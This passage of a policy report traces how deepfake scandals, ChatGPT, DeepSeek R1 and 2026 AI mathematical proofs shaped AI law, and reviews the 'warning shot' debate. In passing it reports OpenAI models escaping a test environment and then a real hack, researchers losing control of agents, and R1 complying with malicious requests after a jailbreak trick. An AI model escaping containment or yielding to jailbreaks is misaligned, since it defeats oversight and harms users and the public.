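The criticism is largely right about the first year. It may prove too harsh in the long run, since large companies tend to prepare for a law before its penalties take effect, and the ministry opened a support desk to help them. The small size of the fines is a more lasting weakness, because a large AI company could treat 30 million won as a minor expense even after the grace period ends. An order to suspend a service would still hurt the company.

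### What ChatGPT changed in each country

In China, ChatGPT influenced the content of chatbot rules more than the decision to regulate chatbots. The Deep Synthesis Provisions would have applied to Chinese chatbots even if OpenAI had released nothing. ChatGPT led regulators to add duties about training data and accuracy. It also brought the agencies responsible for economic growth into the process, which helps explain why the final measures were milder than the draft. It seems to have put a general AI law on the State Council's agenda within months, but China had not passed one by November 2026.

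In South Korea, the duties for high-impact AI come from proposals made before ChatGPT. The labeling rules for generative AI and the duties for very large models appeared only after ChatGPT, Biden's order and the EU's negotiations had made such provisions familiar. The EU's Act grew in much the same way. South Korea would probably have passed some AI law without ChatGPT, given how many bills its legislators had written, but that law would have had less to do with frontier models.

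The two routes also leave the rules vulnerable in different ways. The Cyberspace Administration and its partners could rewrite the Chinese measures as quickly as they wrote them, with no vote and little public argument. But they have kept adding to the measures, probably because the party's interest in controlling information doesn't fade when public attention does. Repealing South Korea's AI Basic Act would take a majority in the Assembly, but the ministry could weaken the act on its own by changing the decree or the guidelines, or by extending the grace period.

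## Deepfake scandals with identifiable victims, 2024 to 2026

Four deepfake scandals between January 2024 and January 2026 led to new rules much faster than general worries about AI did. The table shows the time from the start of each scandal to the adoption of the main rule that followed.

| Scandal | Main rule that followed | Time to adoption | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall imitating President Biden, January 2024 | American ruling on AI voices in phone calls | 18 days | At once |
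| Sexual images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | Almost 16 months | Criminal offences at once, platforms' duties a year later |
| Telegram chat rooms, August 2024 | Amended law on sexual crimes, South Korea | About a month | October 2024 |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, from late December 2025 | EU ban on "nudification" systems | Just over six months | December 2, 2026 |

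### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a political consultant named Steve Kramer had 9,581 automated calls sent to voters there. A voice like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) describes how an acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

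On February 8 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. With a few exceptions, callers who use them therefore need the consent of the person they call, and state attorneys general can sue callers who don't get it.

The FCC had nearly reached this position before the scandal. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), cites a November 2023 inquiry in which the commission had already said that cloned voices appeared to fall under the 1991 law. In comments dated January 16, five days before Kramer's calls, twenty-six state attorneys general asked the commission to confirm this, and no commenter disagreed. The FCC's chairwoman announced her proposal on January 31, according to Inside Global Tech's *State Attorneys General to FCC*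 (2024). The robocall probably sped up the ruling but did not change its substance.

None of the penalties that followed depended on the ruling. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a 2009 law against faking caller ID, which would have applied even if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. He has refused to pay the fine or the judgment, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The ruling has also had less force since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law.

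Kramer testified that he had made the robocalls to draw attention to the lack of rules on AI. He faced decades in prison, so he had good reason to say this. But if he was telling the truth, the robocalls were partly a planned demonstration, and not strictly a focusing event by Birkland's definition.

### From Taylor Swift to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. Within a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. Since 2022, federal law had given a similar right to people whose real intimate images were shared without their consent. The Senate passed the bill that July, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, during the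 Grok scandal.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill that became law, owes more to the cases of schoolgirls targeted with deepfakes than to Swift's. In October 2023, three months before the Swift images, reports began to appear of high school students using "nudify" tools to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into sexual ones. One victim, Elliston Berry of Texas, was 14. She and other victims and their families testified to Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the bill in June 2024.

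Much of the bill's text was older than either scandal. In a conversation published by Lawfare, a campaigner for a federal offence said that its criminal part reused the SHIELD Act, which grew out of an earlier Intimate Privacy Protection Act. Congress had passed neither. *Combatting Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, a flyer from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, promoted SHIELD, DEFIANCE and TAKE IT DOWN together in 2024 and noted that SHIELD did not apply to platforms. Cruz's bill, TAKE IT DOWN, added duties for platforms. This looks much like the *Exxon Valdez* case, in which a scandal advanced a proposal that had been stuck for years.

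Senator Cory Booker held up the Take It Down Act because he thought its language was vague and its criminal penalties too broad. He settled for modest changes after pressure from victims' families, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, which criticises Congress for acting with so little debate. First Lady Melania Trump endorsed the bill, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

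The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. They had until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for these requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The act doesn't punish people who make an image but never publish it, and it places no duties on the companies that develop image generators.

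In 2026 James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the act's criminal provisions, according to the Justice Department. He had used AI to make sexual images of women he had dated and their relatives, and threatened to send the images to the women's families and friends. A judge sentenced him to 15 years that September, 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. Most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, because the new offence carries a much shorter prison term.

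Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that by July prosecutors had charged at least two more men, both accused of posting fake images of many women, and that the government had used the act to seize two websites that hosted images of female politicians, journalists and athletes. Beck doubts that the act will do as much about a former boyfriend or classmate who uses a nudify app alone.

The platforms' duties have been tested less. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces them, warned 12 nudify websites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). The FTC was still asking the public for complaints in late September, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and does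 not seem to have sued a platform by then.

### South Korea's Telegram crisis

In August 2024, journalists and volunteers in South Korea uncovered large numbers of Telegram chat rooms in which people shared sexual deepfakes of women they knew. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reported that the victims included students, teachers and soldiers. Unconfirmed lists of affected schools spread online. According to ABC News, many girls and women deleted their photos from social media, and others held rallies. President Yoon ordered officials to root out such crimes, and police began a seven-month crackdown on August 28. Days later, the police opened their first investigation into Telegram itself.

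The National Assembly voted on September 26 to close the gap in its 2020 deepfake offence, which had required prosecutors to prove that the maker of an image meant to distribute it. The maximum sentence for making one rose from five years to seven, and possessing or viewing one became a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Legislators had a precedent, because the law had punished possessing or watching illegally filmed images of real bodies in the same way since 2020.

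Enforcement was quick and, by the standards of AI law, extensive. Reports to the police rose from 1.85 a day before the crackdown to 12.66 a day in its first four weeks, according to Asia Economy's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. By September 25 police had arrested 387 suspects that year, 324 of them teenagers. The old law was still in force at the time of their alleged offences. In a later operation against online sexual crime, from November 2024 to October 2025, police recorded 1,827 deepfake offences and made 1,438 arrests, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). "Arrest" is a loose translation here, because police formally detained only 72 of these suspects.

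By comparison, police caught 248 people in roughly the first 17 months of the 2020 offence, according to figures obtained by Lee, in *Deepfake and Acquaintance Abuse Punishments Surge*. The monthly rate of arrests was about eight times higher after the amendments. Some of the increase must be due to the broader definition of the offence, but the tools had also become cheaper, more victims were coming forward and the police were trying harder, so the figures cannot show how much the new law achieved.

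Police and two public bodies also helped victims by requesting the removal or blocking of 10,535 videos by spring 2025, according to ZUM News' *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. A further change to the law that June let officers go undercover in cases with adult victims. ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, a summary of another outlet's report, puts arrests at 419 for the first seven months of 2026, which would be about half the previous monthly rate. Such a drop could reflect less crime, a change in how police count, or less enforcement.

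Of the four cases, South Korea's amendments most clearly pass the four-question test. The Assembly adopted them quickly, they are still in force, and police use them frequently.

### Grok and the European rules

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request and post the result publicly. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Some of the images were of children.

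Regulators first responded under existing laws. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By January 15, X had told Ofcom that Grok could no longer make intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). X made the change long before any government had written a new rule. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms.

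The scandal also exposed gaps in recent laws. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it said in February that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits for chatbots. The act mainly covers content that users share with each other, so it may not cover an image that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. In the United States, X did not yet have to remove images within 48 hours, because that part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect four months later. That act also covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not apply to many pictures of women in bikinis.

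The European Union already had two relevant measures, and neither came from a scandal. The first, a directive on violence against women, requires member states to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. Negotiators agreed on it in February 2024, less than two weeks after the Swift images appeared, but the Commission had proposed it in March 2022. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

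The second, the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes, took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on what their systems produce, though providers with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Labels would have done little for the women in the Grok images, since everyone could see that the images came from Grok.

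The Grok scandal led the EU to go further and ban the systems themselves. The Commission's November 2025 plan to simplify the AI Act contained no such ban, but members of the European Parliament pressed for one, and negotiators agreed to it on May 7, 2026. The ban covers selling, providing or using AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It is not limited to dedicated nudify apps, and Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises developers of general image, video and audio models to review their safeguards, for example by filtering training data and checking user requests. The ban took effect only on December 2, so nobody has had time to enforce it.

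The scandal led to a strict ban on one abuse, but the same package postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Both the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) and the European Parliament's *AI Act* announced the package with the ban in the headline, which suggests that the ban helped them present the delays favourably. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) concluded in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the package as a whole weakened the AI Act and emboldened industry lobbyists.

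### Why these laws passed when broader ones stalled

Identifiable victims mattered. Booker's objections to the TAKE IT DOWN Act were reasonable, but he had to defend them to the families of teenage girls who had been targeted with deepfakes. Nobody in a similar position confronted the senators and governors who opposed frontier AI bills, because the people those bills might protect did not know they were the ones at risk.

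It also helped that the conduct was familiar. All these rules except the EU's ban extended older ones on robocalls, intimate images or illegal filming, so legislators could roughly predict their effects. With a frontier AI bill, legislators have to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk from a system that nobody fully understands.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act faced little opposition from companies, and Meta, Google and TikTok supported it. Its critics were mostly civil liberties groups, who feared that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid penalties and objected that the act did nothing to punish false complaints. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works for victims and had long campaigned for a federal offence, said it couldn't support the bill, as Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* recounts. Only two House members voted against the bill, which shows how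 little these objections counted without money or voters behind them.

The companies may have supported these rules partly because few of them restrict AI developers. The American and South Korean rules apply to callers, publishers, viewers and platforms, and none requires an AI developer to test or change a model. ElevenLabs had no new duty after the Biden robocall, whereas California's SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for what their models could do. Of the four rules, only the EU's ban puts a duty on the makers of AI systems, and it came in a package that many of them wanted.

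These four cases can't prove the explanation, because they include only scandals that were followed by a rule. Some places have also passed broad AI laws. South Korea's Assembly approved its AI Basic Act three months after the deepfake amendments, but its members had been introducing AI bills for years, whereas they took a month to pass the amendments.

### The harder case of election deepfakes

Election deepfakes help separate these causes. Their victims, the candidates, are visible and unusually well placed to change the law. But the deepfakes are also political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind, and campaigns find them useful.

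Free-speech objections have not stopped many states from passing laws on AI-generated media in political advertising. More than 30 states had one by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label, and only some prohibit the material. The objections seem to have more effect on how strict the laws are and whether they survive.

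California is the clearest example. In July 2024 Musk shared a parody advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her while she was running for president. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal and promised to sign a bill banning them. By September 17, less than two months after the parody appeared, he had signed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about candidates. Legislators had introduced the bill before the parody, but it still became law sooner after the event than the TAKE IT DOWN Act or the EU's ban did after theirs. On October 2, about two weeks after the signing, a federal judge blocked most of the law at the request of the parody's creator. The same judge struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025.

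The federal government has done almost nothing specifically about election deepfakes. The Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule in September 2024, saying that its existing ban on impersonating candidates applied whatever technology people used. The FCC's robocall ruling succeeded partly because it regulates how a voice reaches someone's phone, not what the voice says about a candidate.

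The state laws had little effect on practice in the 2026 midterm campaign. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made advertisements, 48% of which carried a disclaimer (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, and it called this an undercount. The project later identified 220 AI-made political videos, more than 70% of which carried no disclosure.

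The true share of unlabelled advertisements may be even higher, because the project found some advertisements by searching for disclaimers, which made labelled ones easier to find. But a missing label isn't always illegal, because the federal government and many states don't require one.

Even where a state requires disclosure, enforcement can come too late to help voters. Oregon began the first test of its two-year-old disclosure law in 2026, after Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, posted a series of AI videos during his primary campaign. OPB (2026) reported that the secretary of state's office was still investigating in July, after Lockwood had lost the May primary.

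## Breakthroughs that brought little safety policy, 2019 to 2026

New rules followed both ChatGPT and the Grok scandal, so anyone who studied only such events would overestimate how often striking AI news changes the law. A fairer approach is to first pick advances that surprised specialists at the time, then look at what governments did. GPT-2, GPT-3, AlphaFold and the mathematical proofs of 2026 all surprised specialists, but none seems to have led to a binding safety rule so far. Governments did respond to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but mostly by competing harder.

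### GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. It first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had also suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of such technology more systematically, which was the closest it came to proposing a policy.

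Congress came closest to taking this up in June 2019, when OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, was one of four witnesses at a House hearing on deepfakes. But the committee was mainly worried about faked video. A December 2020 law directed two federal agencies to support research on detecting synthetic media but put no duty on the developers of language models.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and could translate or write simple code after seeing a few examples. Developers were amazed, but until November 2021 they had to join a waiting list to use it. Governments were busy with the pandemic. The main American AI law of the period, the National AI Initiative Act, coordinated research and called for a voluntary guide to managing risks. House members had introduced it in March 2020, before GPT-3 appeared.

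The EU provides a clearer test. The European Commission proposed the AI Act eleven months after GPT-3, and the proposal had no separate category for models like it. GPT-3 influenced the Act later, through specialists. In August 2021 Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model", with GPT-3 as a leading example, and the European Parliament used the term in its 2023 position. A breakthrough that opens no policy window can still add to the proposals available to policymakers, although it is hard to say how much GPT-3 shaped the later law.

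DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In November 2020 its second version won a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to laboratory work. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

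Biologists worried that related tools might help someone design a toxin or a virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But the order came almost three years after the contest, AlphaFold itself was probably far too small to meet the threshold, and President Trump revoked the order. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists adopted a rule for their own profession, promising to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

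Legislators have mostly treated protein research as a benefit of AI. At a House subcommittee hearing on biosecurity, the chairman listed better protein modelling among the ways AI could help patients, then asked whether existing safeguards were adequate (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025).

### DeepSeek R1 and the turn to competition

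DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model reasoned through problems step by step before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and programming tests. Anyone could download it or use it free in an app, which topped Apple's US app chart within a week. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

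In the United States, R1 became evidence in the debate over chip export controls. The US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics said R1 proved that the controls had failed, while supporters replied that DeepSeek's founder had named the shortage of chips as his main problem. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The Biden administration had already considered this step, and the Trump administration reversed course in July.

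Several states banned DeepSeek from government devices, beginning with Texas on January 31. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to remove the company's AI from its systems. These rules are binding, but they protect government data from China and don't limit what a model can help its users do.

Ten days after R1's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that European law did not apply to it. In February the European Commission's president announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The announcement came three weeks after R1's release, a short time to prepare such a plan, so R1 probably made it more urgent but did not inspire it.

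R1 also exposed a weakness in the EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use at each step, times the number of word fragments in the training data. For V3 that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 added comparatively little. The model that had shaken stock markets thus fell outside the presumption. The Commission could still have designated it individually, but it left the threshold where it was.

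South Korea's response resembled Italy's. Several ministries blocked the app on their computers, and on February 15 DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company changed its privacy policy. The government also promised to acquire 10,000 advanced AI chips within the year, and it paid for them from a supplementary budget in May.

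In China, President Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025. The next month the government announced a venture fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan for AI and other technologies. At a Politburo study session in April, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and also for faster legislation and systems to warn of risks, but China has still not passed a general AI law.

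Policymakers could have made a safety argument about R1. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The commerce secretary presented the results as a reason to rely on American AI and did not propose requiring either country's models to meet a minimum standard.

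### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known geometry problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the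 year.

Some safety advocates had long treated the problem as a marker of dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams points out that the skill shown in the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. People could use the proof to support whatever they already believed about AI, as with the CAT scanner in Kingdon's interviews.

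It also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the people involved controlled its announcement. According to *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alpöge found the proof on a Sunday night and asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it. He announced it that Friday, a day after the company's stock market debut.

Congress came closest to holding a hearing on these results on December 1. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists its subject as how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery". One of the four witnesses was Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026), he told members that AI agents had solved many long-standing problems, often with little expertise from the people running them. He did not name the Riemann hypothesis.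 Although the subcommittee had called the hearing to discuss AI's benefits, Tao used the mathematics to argue for strenuous testing and regulation of new models. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

Members of Congress were also writing bills on frontier models during these months, but their stated reasons and the dates point mostly to other causes:

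- In July, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that it followed the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment.
- On September 13, five days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited warnings from experts and executives, and researchers' loss of control over AI agents.
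- On September 16 ARI (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards. They cited the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers, and did not mention mathematics.
- The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) dates from November 19, the day before Alpöge's announcement.

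The earlier proofs may still have influenced policy indirectly, since they were among the clearest signs of how fast AI was progressing. Senator Schiff also wrote that the technology was advancing much faster than expected. The bill that grew out of the November outline would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But that account of the bill and its two main rivals does not mention the proofs.

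AI companies reacted more directly. Two days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pledge not to build models that predict text better than an agreed level until people could better understand and monitor them. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that industry analysts suspected the companies of trying to deflect criticism and shape future regulation.

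The Riemann proof can't yet be called a failure on the four-question test, because its two-year window runs until November 2028. But officials can respond quickly to mathematical results when the stakes are obvious. Hashim and colleagues report that in December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptography.

### A dispute about a profession

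Mathematicians organised a response to the Navier–Stokes result within days. On September 11 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). By "misalignment" they meant a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, whereas safety researchers usually use the word for a model that pursues the wrong goals. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies were rushing to announce results without explaining the ideas or properly crediting earlier work. They called on mathematicians, companies and society to address this urgently, but proposed no law.

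More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The site also published an objection by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that standards of understanding have always changed and that mathematicians can learn to interpret a machine's proofs as they do one another's. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reported that a group of mathematicians also launched an Association for Human Mathematics that week, though they had begun work on it before the Navier–Stokes news.

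An earlier statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, came closer to a policy proposal. Published in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, it deals mostly with professional norms such as disclosing the use of AI. It also urges governments to regulate the industry, but its reasons are military uses, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental costs. It tells policymakers not to believe the hype about AI's abilities, which is nearly the opposite of treating a proof as a warning.

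Mathematicians are an identifiable group with a grievance, and they organised quickly, as Birkland's theory predicts. But their grievance concerns credit, publication and the training of students, which journals and universities mostly decide. Deepfake victims, by contrast, had suffered a harm that criminal law already almost covered. An identifiable group that feels harmed is therefore not enough to produce a safety law unless legislators also have a suitable remedy.

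### What set ChatGPT apart

The table compares these breakthroughs with ChatGPT. All of them were fairly sudden, though GPT-3 was a larger version of a known model and AlphaFold surprised mainly biologists.

| Breakthrough | Public access at first | Apparent harm | Safety proposal ready | Binding safety rule within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small version only | Fake news, spam | Only a call for monitoring | None |
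| GPT-3 | Waiting list | Misuse, bias | None aimed at such models | None |
| AlphaFold | None until 2021 | Little; possible misuse in biology | Voluntary DNA screening | None |
| ChatGPT | Anyone, free | Many vague harms | EU bill; Chinese rules | EU and China; US order later revoked |
| DeepSeek R1 | Anyone, free | Data transfers, Chinese competition | Yes, but governments chose other measures | No new one evident by late 2026 |
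| Riemann proof | Anyone could download it, few could follow it | Disputed sign of future danger | Several US bills | Two years not yet over |

Public access best explains which breakthroughs governments reacted to. ChatGPT is the best evidence. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022, and developers had been paying to use closely related models for months. Training it for conversation made it easier to use, but its underlying abilities were not new. The big change on November 30, 2022 was that anybody could try it, and politicians and regulators responded within months. R1 also gave millions of people a free product, and governments responded within days.

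The proposals already available help explain why the responses differed so much, whereas access does not. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating a general AI law and just after China had finished rules on synthetic content. When R1 appeared, governments already had chip controls, data protection laws and investment plans. The United States is a partial exception, because it had no frontier safety bill when ChatGPT appeared but still created a binding reporting duty, which did not last.

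Apparent harm explains less here than it does for deepfakes, because none of these breakthroughs had obvious victims when it appeared.

Six cases are too few to settle the question, because there are almost as many possible explanations as cases. ChatGPT and R1 both had public access and a sudden surge of attention, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. R1 also shocked the stock market and came from a rival power, and either might have been enough to alarm Washington. GPT-3 might have affected policy if it had not come out during the pandemic. The sample also has selection bias, because these are the breakthroughs that people still remember, and forgotten ones probably changed policy even less. In a better study, specialists would list the most surprising advances each year, before anyone knew how governments would respond, and researchers would follow every advance for two years.

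## The dispute over waiting for a warning event, 2023 to 2026

AI advances that surprised specialists have mostly left safety law unchanged, and some safety advocates have concluded that only a frightening event will change it. They call such an event a "warning shot", meaning a failure or misuse of AI that does serious damage, or nearly does, but leaves people able to respond. Since 2023, advocates have argued over whether to expect one, whether it would help, and what to do in the meantime.

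### The case for expecting one

People often ignore a risk they know about until something makes it feel real. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of its author, who knew some habits were unhealthy but changed them only after a blood test at work showed high triglycerides. Legislators face a similar choice with frontier models, because a safety bill imposes costs now to prevent something that has not happened. A disaster can change their decision, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did after fourteen years of legislative deadlock.

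Warning shots also look more likely than they once did. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that systems would go from seemingly fine to catastrophic with little in between. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption has weakened, partly because models' abilities have turned out uneven. A model might therefore misbehave in public while it is too weak to do irreparable harm.

Hardly anyone recommends in print that advocates simply wait for a warning event. Elmore (2025) founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she reports that people on her own side have often told her "we just have to hope for warning shots". One reader objected that she was attacking a weak version of the idea. The more serious disagreement is about how much a strategy should depend on an event its supporters cannot control.

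### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, who had judged in 2024 that ChatGPT's policy window was too small for advocates' ambitions, makes a detailed case against such dependence in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. He compares it to France's response to German aggression in the 1930s. The French sped up work on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts suited to the previous war, and in 1940 German motorised forces went round it through the Ardennes. France had funded the line by January 1930, three years before Hitler took power. That makes the analogy closer to Kingdon's theory, since the alarm gave new urgency to a plan that already existed.

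Leicht doubts that a suitable shock will come. Safeguards may stop amateurs from causing small disasters, so the first visible disaster may be a very large one caused by a determined group. Near misses seldom make national headlines, and job losses may build up too slowly to alarm people in any one month.

If a shock comes, the public may not connect it to AI. A cyberattack planned with AI looks much like any other, and by the time investigators establish AI's role, legislators may have tightened the rules for power companies and turned to other issues. Harm to children can be just as hard to trace. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told a conference in mid-2026 that action on social media had required whistleblowers and internal studies, and that private conversations with chatbots were an even harder problem (Bracy 2026, *AI risks are here*).

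Finally, Leicht worries that the first big alarm will concern a side issue, such as deepfakes. Politicians would then take positions and write laws around that issue, and later shocks would change policy less.

Events have supported some of this, since deepfake scandals did produce narrow rules on deepfakes. But the first alarm did not settle the law in South Korea, which changed its deepfake rules in 2020 and again in 2024. O'Donovan's work on floods also suggests that repeated events can have a cumulative effect. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 quickly led to a bill in the House, but the escape ended in a real hack, so it was more than a near miss.

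Leicht's remedy has better support. He wants frontier safety advocates to ally with groups they have neglected, such as unions and AI ethics campaigners, so that they benefit whichever issue catches the public's attention. The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is a good example, because concern for children and musicians was a major reason for it.

### Why preparation matters

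A mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, turns these worries into a checklist. To produce an effective response, an event must be:

- likely to happen;
- early enough for people to act on it;
- visceral;
- sudden;
- unexpected;
- something people blame on AI;
- a cause of hostility to further AI development;
- matched by a policy response that is ready to adopt.

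The post applies all but the last condition to several possible disasters and finds weaknesses in each. People might never learn that AI had helped cause a pandemic, since they still dispute where COVID-19 came from. Governments might also respond by using more AI to prepare for the next pandemic. Impressive AI weapons would make armies want more of them. A cyberattack could be visceral, as the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was. It caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, although the hackers reached only the company's billing systems. But the likely response to an AI cyberattack would be to buy AI for defence.

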